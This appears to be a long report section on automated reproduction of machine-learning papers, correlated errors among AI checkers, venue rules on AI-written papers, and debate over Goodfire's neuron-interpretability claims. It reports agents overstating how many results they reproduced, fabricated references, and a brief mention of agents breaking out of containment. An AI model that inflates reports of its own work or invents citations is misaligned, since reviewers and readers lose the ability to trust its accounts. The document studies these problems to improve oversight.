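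### Newer tests of automated reproduction

Later studies give very different success rates, mostly because they use different papers and materials. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and asked them to reproduce one central result from each. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers released with code, data and trained weights. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself and to 15% when there was no code.

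The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so these agents were not the strongest available. Some failures may be due to the papers or to normal variation between runs, because people did not try to reproduce the same results on the same machines. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing time budget, so lack of time was not the main obstacle.

The agents judged their own success poorly. They claimed 128 reproductions, but an AI auditor that traced each number to the run behind it found only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the auditor found 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the auditor found 27. Three people graded the runs without seeing the auditor's scores, and the auditor's F1 score against their verdicts was 0.82 out of 1. F1 falls when an auditor accepts failed reproductions or rejects successful ones.

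The state of the released materials greatly affects whether a paper's results can be reproduced. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 turn the code behind 36 ICML papers into bundles with repaired code, software setup, launch scripts and a guide. Four models then tried to reproduce the results in fresh sessions. Their average success rate was 76.4% with the original code and 92.6% with the bundles. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 21.6 percentage points to 3.9.

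The 92.6% figure comes from a test of only the 1,029 results that human-supervised runs had already matched, so it is not the share of published results that hold up. The team had excluded another 434, including 183 where the code ran but gave an incompatible number and 186 where missing files or faulty code blocked the attempt.

*ReproBridge* also has a better rule than a fixed 5% tolerance for deciding whether two numbers match. It describes a measured result Y as:

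Y = μ + D + ε

Here μ is the average result of running the experiment as specified, D is the shift caused by departing from the specification, and ε is random variation between runs. Repeating a faulty script reduces the uncertainty from ε but leaves D untouched. To estimate the random variation, five people each reproduced the result on a separate server. A new result matches if it lies within this distance of their average:

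distance = 2.776 × s × √(1 + 1/5)

The standard deviation of the five results is s, and 2.776 is the standard multiplier for a 95% prediction interval from five observations. If the five results average 80 with a standard deviation of 1, anything from about 77 to 83 matches. The rule always allows a difference of at least 1%, so rounding differences do not count as failures. A score of 85 would fail, even if higher is better, because it suggests that the agent ran a different experiment. A separate auditor also looks for copied or substituted measurements, because matching numbers alone are not enough.

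Outside controlled tests, SAI, a company that Tan co-founded, used agents to examine all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions, with a median cost of about $8,900 for a full reproduction. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), another Chinese news report, gives the same two counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The share above 80% is about 8% or 9%, depending on the denominator.

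程 warns against treating these failures as fraud. Some papers lacked files, and four depended on models that had gone offline. Others had clearer faults. One advertised a method that trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%. SAI reviews research as a business, so it has a commercial interest in showing that papers need checking.

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, ran a larger exercise called *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). It invited people to have their coding agents try to reproduce any paper from the conference and to publish a log of the attempt, which an automated judge then assessed. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, participants examined 2,226 papers. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of them and found at least one falsified or contested claim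 in 23%. For 242 papers, separate teams got conflicting results. A commenter replying to a post by ProCreations, who came second, counted 363 logs from the leading participant, or about 19 a day, so some logs must have received little human attention.

A failed rerun can be the checker's fault. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, mention that the organisers of the Hugging Face exercise withdrew one claim that a result was false, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. In their audit of 36 papers for the STAI-X 2026 conference, an agent checked 133 tables and figures against the papers' code. Of the 85 unsuccessful checks, 68 gave no reason to ask a paper's authors for anything, often because data were private or a full run was too long. Three of the 48 successful checks still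 raised a problem.

After human review, the audit sent 20 issues to ten papers' authors, who corrected code, supplied missing material or explained what they had meant to release. The reviewers eventually closed all 20, though some results remained unreproduced. The authors' explanations also influenced which code the agent inspected and whether it raised an issue. Relying on these explanations avoids pointless requests, but it could let an author steer a checker away from a weakness in the paper.

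Agents can find many faults without rerunning whole experiments. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agent to check 100 papers against their code. They could obtain code for 87 and reported 609 discrepancies in those papers. Machine-learning researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect, which shows that the findings were mostly sound but not how many faults the agent missed. The agent could find the code behind every result it traced for just 8% of papers.

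Writing new code comes closer to replication. In a test on social-science papers, *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found that agents without the original code got the direction of an effect right for 75% to 91% of the estimates they reproduced. The strongest models matched more than 40% of the numbers exactly after rounding.

### When another AI counts as an independent checker

The fresh session in MechEvalAgent is only partly independent. It has not seen the report and did not write the code, but it runs on the same model.

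Using a different model to check the work helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or basic architecture, or if they are more accurate. More accurate checkers may therefore be less independent of one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of AI judge tended to make mistakes in the same places, even across vendors.

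Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of faults get past both. If the second checker misses 60% of the faults that the first one missed, 12% get through, three times as many. A second checker that always makes the same mistakes as the first would let through the full 20%. Running one model three times, as Bai and colleagues did, can catch mistakes that occur in only some runs, but not a misunderstanding that recurs in all three.

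Disagreement between checkers is a useful warning, but checkers can also agree on a wrong result. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models consistently make the same mistake, no contradiction reveals it.

Shared training matters little when a checker only needs to reproduce a number, because the right script run on the right data gives the same result whichever model runs it. It matters much more when the checker must decide whether the experiment supports the explanation. A model that learned from papers that disable attention heads by setting their output to zero may accept that method without question, and so may a human reviewer who learned from the same papers. An AI rerun can therefore be good evidence that a metric is 0.72 while adding little support for the claim that a particular head causes the behaviour.

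*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) found that subtle changes in the wording of instructions could push agents to search for an analysis that confirmed a result. An author who chooses the checker, writes its prompt and publishes only the favourable run has not obtained an independent check, even if the model comes from another company. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that the conference or journal, rather than the author, choose and control the AI system that runs the code, with human reviewers making the final decision.

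The checker also needs to leave the choice of what to test to someone else, or at least make that choice visible. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes an experiment in which an agent turned the claims of four papers into its own lists of targets. Over 12 runs it matched all 158 targets, but the lists differed from run to run. Readers can learn little from a perfect score on such a list unless they can see what the agent left out. *FactReview* (2026) presents a system that links the evidence from running code to individual claims, which makes such gaps easier to see.

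Tan admits that the team does not know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself. Agreement with human judges is an imperfect standard, since the judges missed the 20-example shortcut. A more direct test would plant known faults in sound interpretability projects, as Litvak did with the text of papers, and count how many the evaluator finds. The faults should include some that cause no errors when the code runs, such as a set of test sentences that all name Mary before John.

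## Rules of preprint servers, conferences and forums for AI-written work

Rerunning someone's code takes time and money, and few people do it unless somebody requires it. Preprint servers, conferences, journals and forums can require it because authors need them to reach readers. Most now have rules on AI-written work. These rules hold people responsible for what they sign, ask authors to disclose their use of AI, or limit how much anyone can submit.

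### Who answers for the text

Journals decided early that an AI system cannot be an author. In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, reasoned that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors took the same position that year. Both bodies want authors to disclose how they used AI tools.

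arXiv, the preprint server where many machine-learning papers first appear, also bars authors from listing an AI tool as an author. Each person who signs a paper is responsible for all of it, however they produced the text. A researcher who posts an agent's report therefore cannot blame the agent for an invented table.

In May 2026 arXiv set clear penalties for breaking this rule. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced them on X, and FlowingData (2026) reprints the posts. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a language model's output, they receive a one-year ban. After that, arXiv accepts their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Dietterich's examples of such evidence were references to papers that do not exist and leftover remarks from the model, such as a note to replace illustrative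 data with the real numbers.

Dietterich argued that arXiv can't trust anything in a paper containing evidence that its authors didn't check the AI's output. This is reasonable, since authors who missed an instruction to fill in the real numbers probably didn't check the numbers either. But the absence of such evidence shows very little, because an agent can look up its references and delete its stray remarks without ever having run the ablations it reports.

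arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a slightly milder practice to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, and only some of them must then submit peer-reviewed work. Typically, arXiv lifts that condition after three such papers. It finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through readers' complaints.

The ban can apply to every author of a paper. Vitomir Kovanovic, a professor at Adelaide University, objects in ScienceAlert that this is harsh when one of dozens or hundreds of authors added an invented reference. Kovanovic also points out that arXiv does not ban people for illogical arguments or poor evidence. Sigurðsson describes two exceptions that address part of the first objection. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts an offending paper, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration. It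 also excuses people who never agreed to be listed as authors. An ordinary paper with five authors does not get the exception for large collaborations, but the shared penalty gives all five a reason to read the whole paper.

Enforcement may be a bigger problem. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026) that staff would have to judge every case and answer every appeal. Richardson argued that authors would have little reason to change if staff pursued only a few cases. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin was more positive, because research has many rules and few ways of enforcing them. Abalkina sees the ban as aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale.

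### What audits of references have found

Most of the evidence behind these penalties concerns references. Software can check whether millions of cited papers exist, but nobody can yet check experiments on that scale.

A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter in *The Lancet*. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, the team found 4,046 fake citations in 2,810 papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. One paper had 18 fake references out of 30. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) shows the share of papers citing a nonexistent source rising from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven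 weeks of 2026.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers. The team, which includes arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, checked 111 million references in preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in journal articles from PubMed Central. Some genuine references fail to match a database because of typing errors or gaps in the index, so the team measured the failure rate before language models came into wide use and attributed the later increase to hallucination. By August 2025 this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

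Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central alone was 8,140 in August 2025, about twice what the *Lancet* audit found there in more than three years. The *Lancet* team counted references it judged to be fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues measured an increase that may also have other causes. The *Lancet* figure is therefore best treated as a minimum. Both teams found that the sharp rise began in mid-2024.

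Most of the growth in fake references came from papers where they were a small share of the citations, rather than from a few worthless papers. People who cite fake references tend to be less experienced. On arXiv, last authors on papers with fake references had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than last authors on comparable papers, so a one-year ban will often fall on someone near the start of a career.

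Existing safeguards catch few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and found that, by August 2025, hallucinated references were 4.5 times as common in them as in accepted papers. But arXiv accepts many more papers than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8% of the hallucinated references were in papers it accepted. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

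Reviewers at machine-learning conferences also miss fabricated references. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Ansari (2026) sorted the references by type in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* and judged 66 to be complete inventions. One listed its author as "Firstname Lastname". Another credited "Nanda, N." with a 2023 article on reverse-engineering part of GPT-2. Neel Nanda did write about mechanistic interpretability that year, so a reviewer in the field could easily think they had read the article. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports about 300 papers with hallucinated references at conferences on language technology.

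A fake reference shows that nobody checked it, but doesn't show that the experiments are wrong, just as the lack of a confirmed fake in 99% of NeurIPS papers doesn't show that those papers are right. Ansari and the *Lancet* team both want venues to check references automatically when authors submit. This would take little effort and keep out fake references. But authors would learn to run the same check first, and a clean reference list would then be even weaker evidence that they had been careful. Sigurðsson similarly argues that detection tools in general have a short useful life because AI systems change and authors adapt.

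### Disclosure and detectors

Conferences rely more on disclosure. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model and warned that it could reject papers without review if they did not. NeurIPS's 2025 policy required authors to describe a model that was important to their method, for instance because it ran experiments, but not one that only corrected their grammar. In 2023, ICML banned text written entirely by a language model. It has since allowed authors to use AI tools as long as they take full responsibility and do not list the tool as an author.

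The distinction NeurIPS drew is useful for AI-authored reports. Readers of a circuit analysis need to know whether an agent chose the prompts, ran the patching and picked the metric, but it hardly matters whether the agent also edited the introduction. A rule that requires disclosure of any AI use can result in the same disclosure statement whether the agent did the analysis or only edited the text.

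LessWrong, a forum that hosts much interpretability work, advises people who write with AI to spend at least one minute on every 50 words and to leave out anything they have not verified or do not understand, according to its 2025 policy. The minimum for a 3,000-word report is therefore an hour, which is enough time to read it closely and notice if the abstract contradicts a table, but probably not to redo an ablation. The forum also uses an automated detector to help find AI-written posts.

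Few people disclose AI use where nobody enforces disclosure. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, studied about 226,000 science and engineering graduates of US universities. They ran the dissertation abstracts through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and compared the results with a sample of full texts. AI writing was absent before 2023 and present in 29% of dissertations filed in 2026. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI, so at most about 17% (5/29) of the students with AI writing disclosed it.

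These students may not have broken a rule. Gross and colleagues found few universities with AI policies that explicitly cover dissertation research. A conference that puts a compulsory question on its submission form will probably get more answers, though it still has to trust that they are true.

Critics object, plausibly, that disclosure penalises honest authors, because reviewers may mark down work they know an agent did, while an author who says nothing runs only a small risk. When Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues had researchers grade two papers by agents, the graders knew that AI had written them, and nobody can tell how much this affected their verdicts. Venues could reduce the penalty by requiring a statement from everyone, including people who used no AI, and by asking what the humans checked. Gross and colleagues tell readers much more than "we used AI" would. They report that Claude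 Fable 5.1 drafted parts of the discussion of results and of the data appendix, and that they substantially revised all of its text.

Detectors could find some undisclosed AI use, but they make mistakes. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested two methods on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when hardly anyone was writing papers with a language model. One, Pangram, flagged none. The other, which estimates the AI-written share of a collection from its choice of adjectives, attributed 13.1% of the review papers to AI, and the researchers had to correct for this. They could not measure errors on newer papers because nobody knows which of those are AI-written. Pangram gave free credits to them and to Gross and colleagues.

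Even a good detector can be wrong in a large share of its flags if AI-written posts are rare. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts, and its detector catches 90% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 200 posts are AI-written, it flags 180 of them and 8 human posts, so about 4% of its flags are wrong. If only 20 are AI-written, it flags 18 of them and about 10 human posts, so more than a third of its flags are wrong. Moderators can use such a detector to decide which posts to read first, but it is a poor basis for automatic bans.

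Elazar and Antoniak also warn that detectors can't distinguish a paper written entirely by AI from one whose author used AI to improve their English. Detectors examine wording, which doesn't show whether a result is true or has been carefully verified.

### Limits on what people can submit

arXiv has also restricted what people can submit and how often. Its first target was papers without new experiments. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced on October 31, 2025 that the computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv explained, in a statement that 404 Media quotes, that language models had made papers fast and easy to write, especially those without new research results. It was receiving hundreds of review articles.

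Elazar and Antoniak tested whether this rule targeted the right papers. In 2025, Pangram flagged 43.3% of the computer science reviews and position papers on arXiv, compared with 23.3% of other papers. arXiv was right that AI writing was more common in reviews, but it posts many more papers of other kinds. The researchers estimated that AI had generated 4,783 review and position papers that year and 26,801 others.

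Both counts are based on titles and abstracts, so they are too high if "generated" means written entirely by AI. When the researchers ran Pangram on the full texts of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 57.9% of them. That share was lower for reviews than for other papers, so correcting for this would make the ratio slightly larger. The data also include only papers that arXiv posted, so they do not show how much time moderators spent on reviews they rejected.

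The rule also affects some subjects far more than others. By the researchers' classification, reviews and position papers made up 49.2% of papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category but 2.4% in computer vision. In arXiv's defence, delaying a survey usually harms other researchers less than delaying an experiment. The rule does not cover an agent's report of a new circuit, because that is a research paper.

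In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, where previously an academic email address had been enough (Gault, 2026). In October, it limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three under consideration at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls this cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to overload the volunteer moderators, who dealt with those few individually.

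| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026, the last month before the cap | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month under the cap | 42,152 |

The October figure comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) and was a record. It was 4.4% above September's, but only about 1% higher per day because October has an extra day. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by an average of nearly 3% a month. One month of data is not enough to tell whether the cap slowed growth or October was just quieter than the trend would suggest.

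The cap is easy to avoid because it applies only to the author who submits the paper. Large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expects. FARS, the automated system that generated 166 papers, would need almost seven years to post them through one account, but 83 people could post them in a month.

Avasthi (2026) argues that the cap fails to target the people causing the problem. A paper mill can rotate submitters as easily as a collaboration can, while a laboratory that finishes three papers at once has to wait. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a moderator's mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's allowance for that month. The cap also covers every subject, although submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the two years when total submissions doubled.

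In a statement that Gault quotes, Dietterich justified the cap by pointing out that a fairly small share of authors takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Careful authors already faced these delays before the cap existed. Avasthi answers that arXiv should then act against that small share. This would be fairer, but the volunteers arXiv is trying to relieve would have to identify those authors. The September submissions alone generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

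The cap may also skew which results people post. arXiv complains of thin, narrow papers and, by Avasthi's account, hopes that authors will submit only their strongest work. A researcher whose agent has tested ten ideas and found one positive result will naturally submit that one, and the nine failures, which readers would need to judge it, may never appear. An author could report all ten in one long paper, and arXiv would do well to encourage this, but the cap doesn't require it.

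Avasthi would rather have arXiv use AI to check submissions and process them faster if they link their claims to raw data, code and version histories. Such records take honest researchers little effort to attach and are hard to fake in bulk. They would help outsiders check a result later, but their presence alone is little proof that the result is correct. In the agents' papers that Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues examined, most of the unsupported numbers did appear in the files, but they belonged to a different experiment or measure.

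### A conference that required AI authors

The Agents4Science conference in October 2025 required each paper's main author to be an AI system, reversing the usual rule. AI systems also wrote the first reviews, and human experts then assessed the more promising papers. The organisers accepted 19% of the complete submissions.

Requiring AI authorship removed the main reason to hide it. Authors also graded the AI's part in each stage, information that dissertations almost never contain. However, people who enter such a conference are presumably keener than most to show what their agents can do.

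The organisers' search at Agents4Science found a match for every reference in only about 44% of submissions. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1% of NeurIPS papers with fabricated references, because people at GPTZero confirmed each NeurIPS case, while nobody confirmed the individual flags at Agents4Science. Still, the result suggests that papers need checking even when readers are told an AI wrote them.

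### Whether anyone has to rerun the code

None of these rules requires anyone to replicate a result or even rerun the authors' code before publication. arXiv states that its moderation is not peer review. NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read the supplementary material, where the code usually is. ICLR and ICML hold authors responsible for their results without repeating the experiments, and LessWrong leaves verification to the person who posts.

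The imaginary report about one attention head, with its outdated script and its test sentences that all name Mary before John, could therefore comply with every rule in this section. Its author could take full responsibility, disclose the agent's work in detail, cite only real papers and submit nothing else that month. The author would have to answer for the mistakes if somebody later exposed them, but none of the rules would have led anyone to check for them.

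Economics shows that a stricter rule is possible. The American Economic Association has a data editor whose team checks authors' code and data before its journals publish a paper. The team checks whether results can be reproduced, so it would catch the outdated script but miss the order of the names. In machine learning, the audit at STAI-X 2026 came closest to this rule. An agent compared 36 papers with their code, and reviewers raised the problems with the authors, but every issue was closed even though some results had still not been reproduced.

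Cost explains part of the reluctance. SAI reported a median cost of about $8,900 for a full reproduction. At that rate, reproducing every paper submitted to arXiv in September would cost around $360 million, although many of those papers have no experiments to rerun. Reproducing only the 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026 would cost about $1.5 million. A preprint server that relies on volunteer moderators could not afford $360 million, but a major conference could plausibly pay $1.5 million, or ask the companies whose researchers wrote many of the papers to contribute.

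## Announcing results before outsiders have checked them

Conference and preprint rules do not bind a company that publishes on its own website, so journalists and investors may read about a result before any other researcher has tried to repeat the work. The interpretability company Goodfire published Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of about 26,000 words, this way on October 15, 2026.

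In an essay, Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, argues that people can understand most of the individual neurons in a network, which much of the field had given up trying to do. A human, not an AI, signed the essay and labelled it a working hypothesis. But AI agents helped with the experiments, the essay makes claims about mechanisms, and within days it had an audience that few peer-reviewed papers get.

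### The cat-and-car neuron

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it appears to respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata was among the people who made this example famous.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to record cats, cars and clocks. It can give each concept its own pair of activations:

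| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Clock | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a cat, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the cat's value for that neuron and adds the results. A cat scores 1, while a car or a clock scores −0.5, which the later layer can treat as "no cat". If a cat and a car appear together, their activations add up and the cat's score falls to 0.5. The scheme therefore works best for things that rarely occur together. Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, although they have nothing in common.

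If networks work this way, researchers have to untangle the patterns before they can study anything. Sparse autoencoders are meant to do this untangling. Cammarata argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, including evidence Cammarata had helped publish.

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report, describes the new reading in detail. Early researchers worked out what a neuron responded to partly by having software generate the image that activated it most. InceptionV1's training data contained many cats and dogs, so the generated images picked up whiskers and fur whether or not these were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team instead kept the generated images to ones that activated the network much as real photographs do. They also looked at what made the neuron's activation most negative.

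With these methods, the team concluded that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, while round objects such as balls and wheels lower its activation. If this explanation is right, a V shape should activate the neuron even without a cat or car, and the fireboat's spray does. Still, someone who looks through enough images can usually find a shape the images share. A harder test would be to edit the V out of a photograph of a car, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the neuron stops responding.

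The other classic case was a circuit in which a car signal seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, apparently stored there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later layer reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the team used agent tools to trace the signal and cut connections, and found that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind, so a theory that much of the field accepted had rested partly on one example.

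Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation as an alternative to superposition. In this account, a neuron comes to detect new patterns during training that develop from ones it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think they were unrelated.

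Leiphone also describes a test of this theory. Cammarata cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Superposition predicts that such a small layer will pack unrelated things into the same neurons. Instead, the 10 neurons covered broader but related things. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

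This counts in Cammarata's favour, but such a result was easy to get in this layer. Superposition works best for things that rarely occur together, and nearly every photograph is full of curves. A layer that has to distinguish hundreds of rare objects would test the theory better.

### What the 99% refers to

The essay reports that 99% to 100% of neurons are "easily interpretable" in the last layer of an updated InceptionV1, an image network with newer architectural features but the same size and training data as the original. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, and Cammarata says that retraining the old design still produces messy deep layers. The high figure is therefore evidence that the old design caused much of the mess, but it doesn't mean that the old neurons were easy to read all along.

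The figures for language models are lower. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while researchers do not yet understand 2% to 4%. A pole is the strongly positive or strongly negative end of a neuron's activation range, and each pole may do something different. If the two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, but those two jobs could be unrelated.

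The image figure comes with no rule for deciding whether a neuron has one job. According to a note on the language-model figures, an automated tool judged the text around an activation, and Cammarata looked more closely at some small samples. In those samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when strongly active. The note also includes a warning that the percentages depend on how many weak activations the researchers count and on what they regard as one thing. Cammarata had removed the overall score from a draft, but early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

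The note also gives an example of how the count can shift. The tool reported unrelated jobs for a neuron that responds to the Titanic. Closer inspection showed that the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Such corrections are legitimate, but re-examining only the neurons that look messy can raise the share of clean ones and never lower it. Researchers should examine the clean-looking neurons just as closely. They should also show the judge random sets of passages, as a null baseline, to see how often it finds a "main job" where there is none.

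Earlier studies found neurons much less interpretable. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small language model scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure. The models, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" have all changed since then, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the rise from 1.7% to 90%.

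Outsiders could check some of this from the start. Goodfire put a browsable version of the improved image network online, and anyone can download Qwen3-32B. But to repeat the audit exactly, outsiders would also need the list of sampled neurons, the text that activated them and the label each one received.

### Praise and objections

*Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a prominent researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". People hope that by reading a model's neurons they can find out why an agent misbehaves and stop it. The industry badly wanted good news about oversight when the essay appeared. It followed a summer of revelations about AI agents breaking out of containment, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in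 MIT Technology Review.

The article, published only four days after the essay, also quoted three critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models is understood, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he also objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

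Potts is not hostile to this kind of research, and wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, that the field's success stories were multiplying fast. The word "hunch" is also fairly close to Cammarata's own label, "working hypothesis".

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Cammarata's figure concerns whether people can describe what a single neuron does. To explain a model's answer, they would also have to know how a vast number of neurons combine to produce it. Cammarata conceded much of this to MIT Technology Review. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata acknowledged that the news was not a full solution, that some people had taken the claims too far, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

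None of these critics had tested the claim. They were experts judging an argument, much as peer reviewers do.

### The follow-up and the first outside tests

Goodfire published its technical evidence on November 10, 26 days after the essay. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Cammarata is one of the five authors, so the paper is not an independent check.

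Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at any moment. For each piece of text, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero. The model's loss, or error, rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the neuron's role in the surrounding circuit. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest, though they concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

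Finally, research agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A separate judge model then had to use the descriptions in three ways:

- Given a passage, it predicted whether the neuron would fire, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It guessed the neuron's activation word by word. Putting these guesses in place of a disabled neuron undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, for strong activations.
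- It wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

These tests are much better evidence than a count of neurons that look readable, because a wrong description would probably fail them. The first test is the easiest. If a description is "Colorado", the judge only has to recognize that random passages are not about Colorado, and it might do worse with passages about Utah. It would also wrongly flag many passages in ordinary text. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both for passages where it does and for passages where it doesn't, only about 2% of the passages the judge flags would strongly activate the neuron.

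In the follow-up, Tigges and colleagues also address a slightly different question from the essay's. They classify neurons mainly by their role in a circuit and treat the similarity of the activating texts as secondary. Their results make the essay's general picture more plausible but do not confirm its 90% figure.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* on LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but asked which prompts and documents Goodfire had used. testingthewaters sees the purpose of interpretability as anticipating behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so an explanation that works on ordinary text may not help where it matters most. The post suggested trying gibberish, attempts to trick the model into harmful answers, system prompts, and patterns the model has to learn on the spot.

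On November 28, an outside team, inneratom-ai (2026), pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Goodfire's figures on how few neurons matter all came from one model. The team ran its own test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons it had to keep active in each to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
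|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

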